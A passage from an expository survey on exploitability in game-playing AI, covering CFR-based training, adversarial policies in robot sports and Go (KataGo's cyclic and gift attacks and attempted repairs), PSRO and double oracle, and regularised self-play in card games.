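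To find a strategy with the highest possible score, they modify CFR. At each iteration $t$, the agent plays a strategy $\sigma_t$ against the fresh reply $f(\sigma_t)$. Let $\bar\sigma$ be the average of all $T$ strategies, and let $\varepsilon$ be an upper bound on how much more any single strategy would have earned per iteration against the same replies. Then

$$\max_\sigma u(\sigma,f(\sigma))\le\max_\sigma\frac1T\sum_t u(\sigma,f(\sigma_t))\le\frac1T\sum_t u(\sigma_t,f(\sigma_t))+\varepsilon\le u(\bar\sigma,f(\bar\sigma))+\varepsilon.$$

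The middle inequality defines $\varepsilon$. The inequalities on either side hold because an opponent's best reply to the wrong strategy cannot hurt the agent more than its best reply to the right one. CFR drives $\varepsilon$ towards zero, so the average strategy's score approaches the best possible.

Their experiments in Leduc hold'em used a learner that this theory doesn't cover, a tree search called UCT. It samples the agent's strategy in $k$ practice games and then plays a fixed counter-strategy. It plays at random with no practice and approaches a best response as $k$ goes to infinity. The researchers trained each strategy against UCT opponents with a set amount of practice, creating a new opponent at every iteration. They then tested these strategies and a near-equilibrium strategy against UCT opponents with different amounts of practice.

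A strategy trained against learning opponents with $k$ practice games earned more than the near-equilibrium strategy did against learners of the same kind with $k$ games or fewer. Learners with far more practice could exploit it. The trained strategies lost only a little to the near-equilibrium strategy, but they were highly exploitable in the worst case.

One objection is that the score depends on the choice of $f$. Davis and colleagues raise this with an example of three strategies that have the same exploitability but are easy, moderately hard and very hard to exploit. A strong learner may fully exploit both the easy and the moderately hard strategy, so both get the same score. A weak learner may fail against both the moderately hard and the very hard one. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend testing with several response functions of different strengths.

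Exploiters that use the same algorithm at different strengths may all miss the same weakness. A strategy that resists UCT might lose to a learner that explores differently, and the experiments did not test this. The proposal works best when the developers know what kind of opponents to expect. If they don't, a good score, like any result against a chosen set of exploiters, may not hold against other opponents.

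### Pokémon agents that beat skilled people

The gap between playing well and being hard to exploit is especially wide in competitive Pokémon. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for the format of the official Video Game Championships. Each player brings a team of six Pokémon, picks four for the battle and has up to two on the field at once. Both players choose their moves simultaneously, and neither sees the exact statistics of the other's team. A single observation is therefore consistent with at least about $10^{58}$ possible states, far too many to compute the exact posterior that ISMCTS-BR requires.

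The researchers trained agents on sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams and took the highest-rated agent from each group. They trained exploiters against these four with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each exploiter started from a policy that imitated human players, because starting from random play would have left it without a learning signal. After three million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against all four agents.

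The agent trained on a single team lost almost every game to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, but it had also won matches against people. It won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. These samples are small, and the researchers did not test the other three agents against people.

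The agent that had played people lost even to an agent that was not specially trained to exploit it. The first agent had started from the imitation policy and then trained against its own earlier versions. The second trained in the same way but without the imitation policy, and it won 83 of 100 games against the first despite having a lower overall rating. The second agent lost 62 of 100 games to a third, which lost 83 of 100 to the first. The three agents therefore formed a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, that their ratings did not show.

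Training on more teams did help agents play with new teams. In games using four teams that none of the agents had trained on, the 30-team agent beat the one-team agent 67 times out of 100. But the exploiter still won almost every game against the 30-team agent. Because all four agents lost nearly every game to their exploiters, the final scores do not show whether any of them was harder to exploit. The number of training steps each exploiter needed might have shown this, but Angliss and colleagues report only the result after three million steps.

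People also found weaknesses in the one-team agent. According to feedback from the human tests, it was very strong at first but played worse in certain situations, and strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. This observation is informal, not measured, but the players had neither a copy of the agent nor millions of practice games, so at least some of its weaknesses were probably not hard to find.

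## Training a new exploiter after the agent has been repaired

Most of the exploiters above attacked unmodified agents. The most direct test of transfer is to find an exploiter, train the agent until that exploiter fails, then freeze the repaired agent and train a new exploiter against it. If the new exploiter wins, the robustness gained from the repair did not carry over to it.

### A blocker that lies down

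Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, ran this test in simulated sports between two robots. These are imperfect-information games because the robots move at the same time, although each robot sees the positions of the other's joints. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner was trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, and a blocker trained the same way beat it about 48% of the time.

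The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. This exploiter never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, the runner fell over without any contact, and the exploiter won about 86% of games. A blocker that went limp won less than 1%, so the particular position matters. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the exploiter in 99% of games. But this repair would make the runner weaker against the normal blocker, which beat the blinded runner in 78% of games.

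The researchers then trained the runner further to try to repair it. One version trained only against the exploiter, while the other faced either the exploiter or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each game. Both repairs cut the exploiter's win rate to around 10%. The first version lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The second did better, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose to 57%.

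New exploiters trained against the two repaired runners won at least as often as the old exploiter had before the repair. They used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the repair seems to protect against attacks that only confuse the runner. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from repairs to a single runner, and the exploiters may have learned to trip it because tripping was easier to discover.

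The new exploiters also beat the original runner, so the repair had not created this weakness. In the rock-paper-scissors example, by contrast, training against the paper player turned an agent that narrowly beat rock into one that always lost to it. Fixing weaknesses one by one could in principle remove them all if they were all there from the start, but the process may never end if each repair creates a new one.

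### One adversary or many

One remedy is to train against several exploiters at once. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tried this with simulated walking robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. The adversary adds limited disturbances to the robot's movements and gains whatever reward the robot loses. In the paper's illustration, a robot walks east while the adversary supplies wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push against it and may become unstable when the wind stops. If each run uses one of several adversaries chosen at random, the robot has to learn to handle wind from either side.

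The researchers trained robots in separate runs and then swapped the adversaries between runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while robots trained with three did well against their own adversaries and those from other runs. The researchers also tested the robots with altered friction, which the adversaries could not fully imitate. A one-legged robot earned an average reward of 472 after training without an adversary, 913 with one, 1,598 with three and 1,565 with five. For a four-legged robot, the number of adversaries made little difference (3,206 with one, 3,272 with three and 3,203 with five).

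This swap is a weaker test than the one in *Adversarial Policies*, because the unfamiliar adversaries had trained against other robots, not the one they now faced. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) instead trained new exploiters in two games with hidden information. In one of them, Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a light beam, and each sees only part of the grid. Exploiters overtook ordinary self-play agents after fewer than 15 million steps on average, although the agents had trained for 25 million. Agents that had trained against 20 to 80 opponents generally resisted exploiters for longer, and larger groups helped more, but the results were noisy. Training with 80 opponents also takes 81 times as many steps as training the agent alone.

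In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. An exploiter in the informed role earned almost twice as much as a self-play opponent in that role, while one in the uninformed role gained little. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the informed player misleads the other with its movements. The attack worked only after they added a channel through which the players could send each other messages with no direct effect on the game. Against agents that had trained with a group of opponents, new exploiters in the informed role no longer did better than the self-play opponent, even with twice as many training steps as the agent. Two opponents were enough, and adding more brought no significant improvement. Training with several opponents can therefore sometimes stop a new exploiter, at least in a small game and with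 one learning algorithm.

### Repairs to KataGo

A longer series of repairs comes from Go, which has no hidden information. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with tree search. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move, and recent versions play at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an exploiter against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with weak ones. Timbers and colleagues had used a similar method against AlphaZero. The exploiter learned to make KataGo pass too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 test games.

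A new exploiter trained against the repaired KataGo found the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. The exploiter otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the exploiter's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

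From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from cyclic positions. Wang and colleagues attacked one of the resulting networks, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two later ones in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). The table shows how often the exploiters won. KataGo used 4,096 visits against the new exploiters unless otherwise noted in the table, and often fewer against the known ones.

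| KataGo network | known exploiters, after the repair | new exploiters |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing rule | passing attack: 0% | cyclic attack: 95.7% |
| May 2023 | original cyclic attack: 0% | cyclic variant: 47% |
| December 2023 | original cyclic attack: 0% | cyclic variant: 65%; gift attack: 91% (512 visits) |
| May 2024 | December's cyclic variant: 3%; gift attack: 0% | another cyclic variant: 75% |

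With 512 visits, KataGo's December 2023 network lost 91% of its games to the cyclic variant. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that this attack took 19% as much computation as the defence. The corresponding figures in the published version are 92% and 8%, apparently for the attack on the May 2024 network.

The 47% result shows that an opponent that loses to amateurs can still make KataGo blunder in almost half their games. It does not prove that the network is exploitable, since a copy of KataGo would win half its games.

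### The same exploiter, a variant and a different attack

Resistance to the original exploiter is the easiest result to achieve, and every repair in the table achieved it or came close. An agent resists a variant if it also withstands an exploiter that wins by similar means, usually the original one after further training. KataGo's training on cyclic positions did not protect it against variants or against a different kind of attack.

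The gift attack is the clearest example of an attack that differs in kind from the cyclic attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, so a dead group of the exploiter's stones comes back to life. To encourage exploration, the researchers started this exploiter from an early version of the original exploiter that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. If they had just continued training the original exploiter, they might have found only variants of the cyclic attack.

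As in You Shall Not Pass, the repair probably did not create this weakness. KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudge the positions that the gift attack produces.

Whether two attacks count as variants or as different attacks depends on the player facing them. A human can answer every cyclic attack the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured, so someone who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat the others. KataGo had trained on many such positions but could still lose to each new shape of ring or inner group. Describing an agent as "robust to cyclic attacks" can therefore overstate what it has learned.

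### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive repair, starting from the 2022 network. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the network and trained the exploiter further. After nine rounds, the network could beat all the exploiters it had trained against, usually losing only a few per cent of games. But this robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries", according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

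The ninth exploiter, which the network had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two others, trained separately as a check, won 81% and 91% at 512 visits but 4% and 5% at 4,096. All three used cyclic attacks. The repairs also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, where the 2022 network beat its repaired successor in 66% of games.

The fifth, sixth and eighth exploiters did badly against the networks they were trained to beat once those networks used 16 visits or more. But the ninth exploiter beat all the earlier networks even at 4,096 visits, so those networks had been vulnerable and the earlier exploiters had failed to find out how to beat them. Anyone who had stopped after the sixth round might have wrongly concluded that the repairs were working. A retest can therefore miss weaknesses, just as the first test can.

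### Whether attacks became more expensive

The first exploiter, which used the passing attack, was trained in 20 GPU-days (days of computation on one graphics processor of a particular type). The original cyclic exploiter took 2,223, although part of that went into beating KataGo with search, which the passing attack could hardly do. Another 1,155 GPU-days of training raised its win rate against the May 2023 network to only 47%. Wang and colleagues found that each percentage point of win rate took more compute than it had against the unrepaired network, and thought that training KataGo much further against such attacks might make the compute needed to exploit it prohibitive.

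The amount of training used to exploit later networks did not rise steadily. The variant that won 65% against the December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days of additional training, while the one that won 75% against the more thoroughly trained May 2024 network took 293. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the earlier run, not to the earlier network being harder to exploit.

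The nine-round experiment also had mixed results. At 256 visits, one of the two separately trained exploiters won over 60% of games against the final network after about 500 GPU-days, less training than the original cyclic exploiter had needed to beat the unrepaired network. At 4,096 visits, it was winning only 4% when it stopped improving, after 1,401 GPU-days. So the repairs made attacks harder mainly when KataGo searched a lot. That protection may not last, because the original exploiter had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against heavy search.

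The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine exploiters took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This favours a defender who already knows the attack, but one preparing for unknown attacks must also spend compute finding them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but that the resources needed to find new attacks are the bottleneck.

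### Replacing the network

Other strong Go programs share the cyclic weakness. The original exploiter beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, without having trained against either. All these programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that this is why such networks evaluate large groups badly.

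To test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from its own games and beat professionals in two games out of three. The original exploiter won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore conclude that the convolutional design is not the whole cause, and they now consider self-play training a likely cause.

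The drop to 2.5% would have looked like success if the researchers had stopped there. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a similar improvement in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. Those games came from the existing exploiter, so the result is little evidence of resistance to one trained against the new network.

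### From Go to games with hidden information

In some ways Go is a favourable case for repair. It has no hidden information, so it has an optimal strategy that never randomises, and amateurs can easily learn to counter a cyclic attack. Hidden information therefore cannot explain why the repairs failed against new exploiters, and there is no obvious reason to expect narrow repairs to do better in poker.

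Repaired agents could do worse in imperfect-information games than in Go, where a correct repair need not make the agent weaker against other opponents. In Go, capturing the group inside the ring is the right move against any opponent. In Kuhn poker, an agent that has learned to fold every queen can be trained against an opponent who bluffs with every jack. It then learns to call with every queen, so an opponent who never bluffs can bet a king and win two chips from it instead of one. The repair creates a new weakness, as in rock-paper-scissors. Go experiments cannot show how often this happens, because the new exploiters in Go mostly found weaknesses that were already there.

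In small imperfect-information games, unlike in Go, researchers could compute an exact best response after each repair. They would then know whether the agent had become less exploitable overall or the new exploiter had failed to learn.

Recent experiments with card games and similar games cover parts of the test. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, found that an agent that had beaten one of China's top ten Hearthstone players was highly exploitable in a related card game, Legends of Code and Magic. This covers the first step, exploiting the agent, but not the repair. The Pokémon experiments of Angliss and colleagues come closer to the full test. New exploiters beat even the agent that had trained on the most teams, but that training was not a response to a known exploiter.

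*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests whether an agent recovers when it continues training under attack, using versions of Leduc hold'em with more cards. Instead of playing a hand, the attacker removes some of the agent's legal actions before the agent chooses. In a version with five card ranks, the attacker did 2.3 times as much damage as random removal, and the agent did not recover with further training. But an agent may have no good reply to learn once its best actions are removed, and an ordinary exploiter leaves all of the agent's legal actions available.

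## Small games: training against opponents that change

KataGo's repairs protected it against known exploiters but rarely against new ones. In two-player zero-sum games, however, training against exploiters provably protects an agent against any opponent if the agent faces a new exploiter in every round and each exploiter is a best response. Practical methods usually don't meet these conditions. Small games are the best place to find out how much that matters, because exploitability can be computed exactly in them.

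### A new best response in every round

Write $u(\sigma,b)$ for the agent's average payoff in one seat when it plays $\sigma$ against an opponent who plays $b$. In round $t$ of training, the agent plays $\sigma_t$ and the opponent plays $b_t$, a best response to $\sigma_t$. The agent's regret after $T$ rounds is how much more it would have earned with the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight against the same opponents:

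$$R=\max_\sigma\sum_{t=1}^T u(\sigma,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^T u(\sigma_t,b_t).$$

*Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation* (Davis, 2015) divides this quantity by $T$, but the proof is easier to follow with the total.

A learner can keep its regret low without knowing what the opponent will do next. One method, regret matching, tracks how much more the learner would have earned in total by always playing each action. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. CFR applies this rule separately in each information state. Its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, so $R/T$ shrinks towards zero, although halving it may take four times as many rounds.

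Let $\bar\sigma$ be the agent's average strategy over all rounds. Then for every opponent strategy $b$,

$$\begin{aligned}
u(\bar\sigma,b)&=\frac1T\sum_t u(\sigma_t,b)\\
&\ge\frac1T\sum_t u(\sigma_t,b_t)\\
&=\max_\sigma\frac1T\sum_t u(\sigma,b_t)-\frac RT\\
&\ge v-\frac RT.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because playing the average strategy amounts to picking one of the agent's $T$ strategies at random before each game. The second holds because $b_t$ is the worst possible opponent for $\sigma_t$, so $\sigma_t$ earns at least as much against $b$. The third is the definition of regret. The last holds because the $T$ opponents together amount to one mixed strategy, and against any opponent strategy the agent has some reply that earns at least the value of the game, $v$.

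Since $b$ can be any opponent, the average strategy falls short of $v$ by at most $R/T$ in the worst case. The same argument works for the other player. Exploitability is the average of the two shortfalls, so it is at most $R/T$ if $R$ is the larger of the two regrets.

The second line fails when the exploiter is frozen, because the exploiter is then a best response to the agent's first strategy but not to the later ones. Another opponent may do far more damage to those later strategies. The remaining steps show only that the agent does nearly as well as possible against the frozen exploiter.

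In rock-paper-scissors, the average of an agent's strategies can be less exploitable than its latest strategy. A regret-matching agent starts by playing each move with probability one third. Every reply to this is equally good, so suppose the opponent plays paper. Scissors would have earned the agent more, so it plays scissors in the second round and loses to rock. In the third round it plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, and the best response is scissors. The average of these three strategies is one ninth rock, three ninths paper and five ninths scissors. Its exploitability is about 0.22, well within the bound of 0.56, while the third strategy can lose 0.67 per game.

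If the opponent instead plays paper in every round, the agent switches to scissors after the first round and never changes again. After 100 rounds, $R/T$ is 0.01, but the exploitability of the average strategy is 0.99.

If each exploiter earns up to $\delta$ less than a best response would, the second line of the proof loses at most $\delta$, and the bound becomes $R/T+\delta$. Slightly weak exploiters therefore loosen the bound only a little, but very weak ones make it almost uninformative.

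Ordinary CFR replaces the best responses with a second regret-minimising player. If the two players' regrets are $R_1$ and $R_2$, adding the two definitions of regret shows that the exploitability of their average strategies is $(R_1+R_2)/2T$. So self-play can produce a safe strategy if both players keep their regret low and the agent, after training, plays its average strategy rather than its latest one.

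### CFR-BR and weaker exploiters

CFR-BR applies the first proof by training a CFR player against an exact best response, which the program recomputes as the player changes. In limit hold'em, the CFR player has to use an abstraction, while its opponent can tell all hands apart. The last line of the proof then holds with $v$ replaced by a lower value, the most that any strategy in the abstraction can guarantee. The average strategy therefore approaches the least exploitable strategy in the abstraction.

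Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, used CFR-BR to find the least exploitable limit hold'em strategy reported until then. In an abstraction with 5.8 billion information states, the published run ended with an average strategy that was exploitable for 63.5 mbb/h, according to Johanson's thesis. The player's latest strategy was less exploitable, at 41.2 mbb/h. The proof doesn't cover individual strategies, but Davis derives a weaker guarantee for them. No strategy can earn more than $v$ against its best response, so only a few can do much worse than the bound on the average. If $R/T$ is 1 mbb/h, at least nine in ten of the strategies have an exploitability of 10 mbb/h or less.

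A strategy with a lower worst-case loss can still lose more to some opponents. Davis compared a CFR-BR strategy with a CFR strategy from an abstraction of the same size, using best responses that were also limited to abstractions. The CFR-BR strategy lost much less to an unrestricted best response, but it lost more than the CFR strategy to best responses from smaller abstractions and from one about twice as large as its own. CFR-BR trains the agent against an opponent who sees every card and knows the agent's whole strategy, and Davis suggests that this makes the agent too cautious against weaker opponents.

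Davis also trained an agent against weak exploiters that were rebuilt throughout training. The game was an abstraction of limit hold'em with 3.6 million information states, and each exploiter was a frequentist best response, the method from the 2007 poker experiments, built from only 10,000 observed hands. After 24 hours the agent was still losing to exploiters built this way, while ordinary CFR beat them by 75 mbb/h after 20 minutes. With more time the agent overtook CFR on this test, but its exploitability within the abstraction levelled off above 1,000 mbb/h, compared with 4 for the CFR strategy and 750 for a player who folds every hand.

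The agent kept improving against its exploiters even after its exploitability had stopped falling and begun to rise slightly. Rebuilding the exploiter was therefore not enough to make the agent safe. Every exploiter was limited by a model based on 10,000 hands, and the agent learned to beat opponents with that limitation.

### Fictitious play and double oracle

CFR-BR needs a best response for every small update, which takes a lot of compute if each best response requires a full training run. Two older methods let the agent change in larger steps.

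In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new strategy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. If an agent plays rock-paper-scissors this way against itself, starting from rock, the next strategy is paper. Paper is also the best response to half rock and half paper, so the method adds it again. Against the resulting average, one third rock and two thirds paper, scissors does as well as paper. If ties go to the newer action, the exploitability of the average falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and it continues towards zero. The latest strategy is always a single action, so its exploitability is always 1.

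Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, uses an equilibrium to weight the old strategies. It keeps a pool of strategies for each player and computes an equilibrium of the smaller game in which both players must choose from their pools. It then adds to each pool a best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy, chosen from all the strategies in the full game. When both best responses are already in the pools, the equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the full game.

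In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the agent plays rock and its exploitability is 1. The best response is paper, and once that is added to the pool, the equilibrium is to play paper every time. The agent now never loses to an opponent in its pool, but scissors always beats it, so its exploitability is still 1. When scissors is added, the agent plays each move a third of the time and its exploitability drops to 0. A pool may therefore give no protection until it is complete, because the agent's strategy accounts only for opponents already in it.

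In the worst case, double oracle has to add every deterministic strategy, which is infeasible even in Leduc hold'em. It often finishes much earlier, but Rudolph and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhang and Sandholm that proves exponential lower bounds for the method. Slow convergence is a particular problem with neural networks, since each new best response is a separate reinforcement-learning problem.

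Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the deep-learning version of double oracle. It trains each best response by reinforcement learning and estimates the payoffs of the small game by having the strategies in the pools play one another. Its best responses are therefore only approximate, and it usually stops long before the pools are complete.

### When a larger pool is less safe

In rock-paper-scissors, the second strategy in the pool did not help. In other games, it can make the agent worse. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions, in which the second wins 1 from the first and the third wins 2 from the second. Double oracle starts with the first action and has an exploitability of 1. After adding the second, it plays only that one, and exploitability rises to 2. (The paper sums exploitability over both players,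 so its figures are twice as large.) In a nine-action version, exploitability rises after every iteration except the last, so stopping early leaves the agent more exploitable than it was at the start.

The paper's remedy, anytime double oracle, computes the agent's mixture against an opponent that can play any strategy, though the agent is still limited to its pool. In the three-action example, the agent plays the first action two thirds of the time and the second one third, which lowers its exploitability from 2 to 2/3. In rock-paper-scissors with only rock and paper in the pool, it plays one third rock and two thirds paper, which lowers its exploitability from 1 to 1/3. Adding a strategy to the pool can never make this agent more exploitable, because the agent can play it with probability zero.

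The method can stall while the agent is still exploitable. Against an opponent who plays rock one third of the time and paper two thirds, paper and scissors are both best responses. If the program returns paper, which is already in the pool, the pool stops growing. The exact method avoids this by requiring a new best response, but McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that this could be difficult when the best response comes from reinforcement learning.

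Solving a game with an unrestricted opponent takes too much computation in large games, so Anytime PSRO approximates the solution. A single exploiter keeps learning while a regret-minimising rule adjusts the mixture of policies against it. The regret proof would apply if the exploiter were always a best response. Because the exploiter only approximates one, exploitability can rise again, though it seldom did in the experiments.

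With table-based learning in Leduc hold'em, Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO, although both ended up far more exploitable than CFR. With neural networks, the two performed about equally well in Leduc, but Anytime PSRO's exploitability fluctuated less. Anytime PSRO also did better than PSRO in Goofspiel, where the researchers had to estimate exploitability by training exploiters. In a game with continuous actions, PSRO needed about five million training games to become as hard to exploit as its random starting strategy.

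### Agents that fit their training partners

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), who introduced PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, were also concerned that two agents that learn together may adapt too closely to each other. To measure this with joint-policy correlation, they trained several pairs of agents in separate runs that differed only in random seed, then paired agents from different runs. If $D$ is the average score of agents that trained together and $O$ the average score of those that did not, the proportion of the score lost is $(D-O)/D$.

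In small laser-tag games, agents that had learned only alongside each other's current policy lost much of their score with unfamiliar partners. Training against mixtures of earlier policies reduced this loss considerably. This is evidence of transfer, but the new partners, like the swapped adversaries of the walking robots, had not trained to exploit the agents they met. An agent could therefore lose little score with new partners and still be highly exploitable.

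### Seven thousand training runs

In theory, methods that train against a pool of opponents seem to have an advantage, because fictitious play and double oracle eventually reach an equilibrium, while naive self-play can cycle forever. Rudolph and colleagues tested whether this advantage holds when neural networks do the learning. They compared seven algorithms on five games with millions of information states each: Liar's Dice and two versions each of Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks.

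In the comparison, NFSP represents fictitious play, PSRO represents double oracle, and ESCHER represents the CFR family. R-NaD comes from a line of work on making the latest strategy itself approach an equilibrium. The other three algorithms, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, are policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that did well. They train by self-play without a pool and with an incentive to keep the policy random.

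For each game and algorithm, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds each. They then retrained the best five settings with ten new seeds, so that a lucky first result could not decide the outcome. Across all games and algorithms, this came to 7,000 runs of ten million steps each, and they computed the exact exploitability of the resulting strategies.

None of the other four algorithms outperformed the three policy-gradient methods. NFSP and R-NaD matched or approached them in some cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was uncompetitive everywhere. PSRO did badly in three of the games, but in standard Dark Hex it found an equilibrium under several settings with some seeds but not others. This game may suit PSRO because the first player can force a win without randomising, so a single good best response can be enough.

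Direct matches gave a similar ranking. In Liar's Dice, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, magnetic mirror descent averaged 0.49 per game against PSRO, winning about three quarters of the games, and 0.09 against NFSP.

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established that policy-gradient methods are better in general. Four of their five games are rather similar. They tested only the original PSRO and NFSP, not the dozens of later variants such as Anytime PSRO. They searched for settings near the defaults and may have missed better ones further away. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after ten million steps, which matters most for PSRO because it divides its steps among many best responses. They also expected the pool methods to lose and tuned those methods themselves, so they published all their settings and results for others to check.

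The experiments show that a long-run guarantee can be of little use within a realistic amount of training, and that an agent can become fairly safe without ever training against a dedicated exploiter. They don't show that pools of opponents are useless.

### How regularisation stops the cycling

Regularisation counters the cycling of naive self-play with a penalty for straying too far from a reference policy. Magnetic mirror descent chooses its next policy by maximising

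$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated payoff of action $a$ and $\pi_t$ is the current policy. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term rewards winning. The middle term pulls the policy towards $\rho$, the "magnet", which may give every action the same probability. The last term prevents large changes to the policy. PPO and PPG have terms with similar effects.

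The effect is easy to calculate for an agent that learns rock-paper-scissors against its own current policy, with a step size $\eta$ of 0.3 and a starting policy close to equal thirds. Without the magnet, the small imbalance between the actions rotates and grows by about 1.5% per update, reaching ten times its original size after roughly 160 updates. With a uniform magnet and $\alpha=0.1$, the imbalance shrinks by about 1.5% per update, and the policy spirals in towards equal thirds. The latest policy becomes safe, so the agent doesn't need to store old policies or compute an average.

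The pull must be strong enough to stop the cycling, but if it is too strong, it makes the policy play bad moves, because the equilibrium of most games is not uniform. Suppose one action is always worth 1 and another is always worth 0. With a uniform magnet, the policy ends up choosing the worse action 0.7% of the time when $\alpha=0.2$ and 27% of the time when $\alpha=1$.

The PPO settings that work in games with hidden information include more randomness than researchers normally use for single-agent problems, so researchers may never have tried them in earlier comparisons. Rudolph and colleagues think this helps to explain why PPO had a poor reputation in these games.

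### Old opponents and fixed opponents in Big 2

Regularisation does not directly prevent forgetting. Once opponents stop using a strategy, training no longer rewards the agent for remembering the right reply to it, as the first repair of the runner in You Shall Not Pass showed. Keeping old opponents in a pool protects against forgetting, but the agent then spends part of its training on opponents it can already beat.

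*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared these options in a card game where four players race to get rid of 13 cards each. Some agents trained against their current policy, some against a mixture that included up to 20 saved versions, and some only against "Smart", a fixed program with hand-written rules. Each agent trained for 320,000 games, then played 1,000 test games against three copies of the same opponent. A player of equal strength would win 25% of these games.

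The table shows win rates for PPO and for Monte Carlo Q, which learns to estimate the payoff of each action. "Greedy" is a simpler program that always plays its weakest legal cards.

| Training opponents | PPO against Greedy | PPO against Smart | Monte Carlo Q against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 64.8% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Current and old versions | 61.6% | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Smart only | 55.4% | 37.8% | 29.9% |

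Training against the current policy gave the best results, even in tests against Smart. This is surprising because an agent trained long enough against Smart alone should learn a best response to it, and no other agent could do better against Smart. Patwa suggests that a deterministic opponent keeps leading the game into similar situations, so the agent explores too little to find that best response. The current policy improves along with the agent and keeps exposing the agent's current mistakes. Patwa thinks that including old versions makes training less informative, because the agent has already learned to beat some of them.

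The evidence for this explanation is limited. Patwa trained only one agent per condition, and the difference between two PPO agents' results against Smart has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points from chance in the test games alone. The current policy's 2.9-point lead over the mixture could therefore be luck, although the current policy also did better in the other five comparisons.

The conditions also differ in how much training data each game provides. The agent learns from the decisions in all four seats when the current policy plays them all, but from only one seat when it trains against Smart, so the same number of games provides roughly a quarter as many examples. Seats played by old versions of the policy don't provide examples either. Part of the advantage of self-play may come from having more data.

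Patwa expects that training against old versions of the agent might improve robustness in longer runs. The experiment cannot test this, because none of the three test opponents adapts to the agent. The results still fit the account of regularisation. PPO's win rate against Smart was 37.1% without an incentive to play randomly, 43.5% with a moderate incentive and 39.7% with one twice as strong.

### Noise from randomised play

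Randomising also makes it harder for an agent to judge its own actions. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) illustrates this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium both players choose at random, so heads and tails are equally good. But after any single game, the standard estimate used in PPO can attribute the whole win or loss to the first player's choice, although the result depended on the other player's random choice.

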